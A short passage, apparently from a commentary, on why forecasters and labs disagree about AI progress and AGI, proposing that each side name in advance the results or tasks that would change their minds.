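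Naam and METR would still disagree, even if neither thought Anthropic was lying, because they differ over what to infer about real research from benchmark scores. Access to Anthropic's data alone won't settle the dispute, because METR's own team read it and didn't fully agree on what it meant. It would help more if Anthropic published success rates on its researchers' everyday tasks, as OpenAI does, and if both sides said beforehand which results would change their minds. For example, Narayanan could name a level of improvement for software users that would count against his view, and Christiano could say what a slowdown would look like in its first year.

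Huang says AGI has arrived and Karpathy thought it was a decade away, yet they might agree on almost everything today's models can and can't do. If so, they disagree about what AGI means, which no audit or experiment can resolve. To check this, each would have to name a task that an AI must complete before he would call it AGI, and say who decides whether the AI has completed it.
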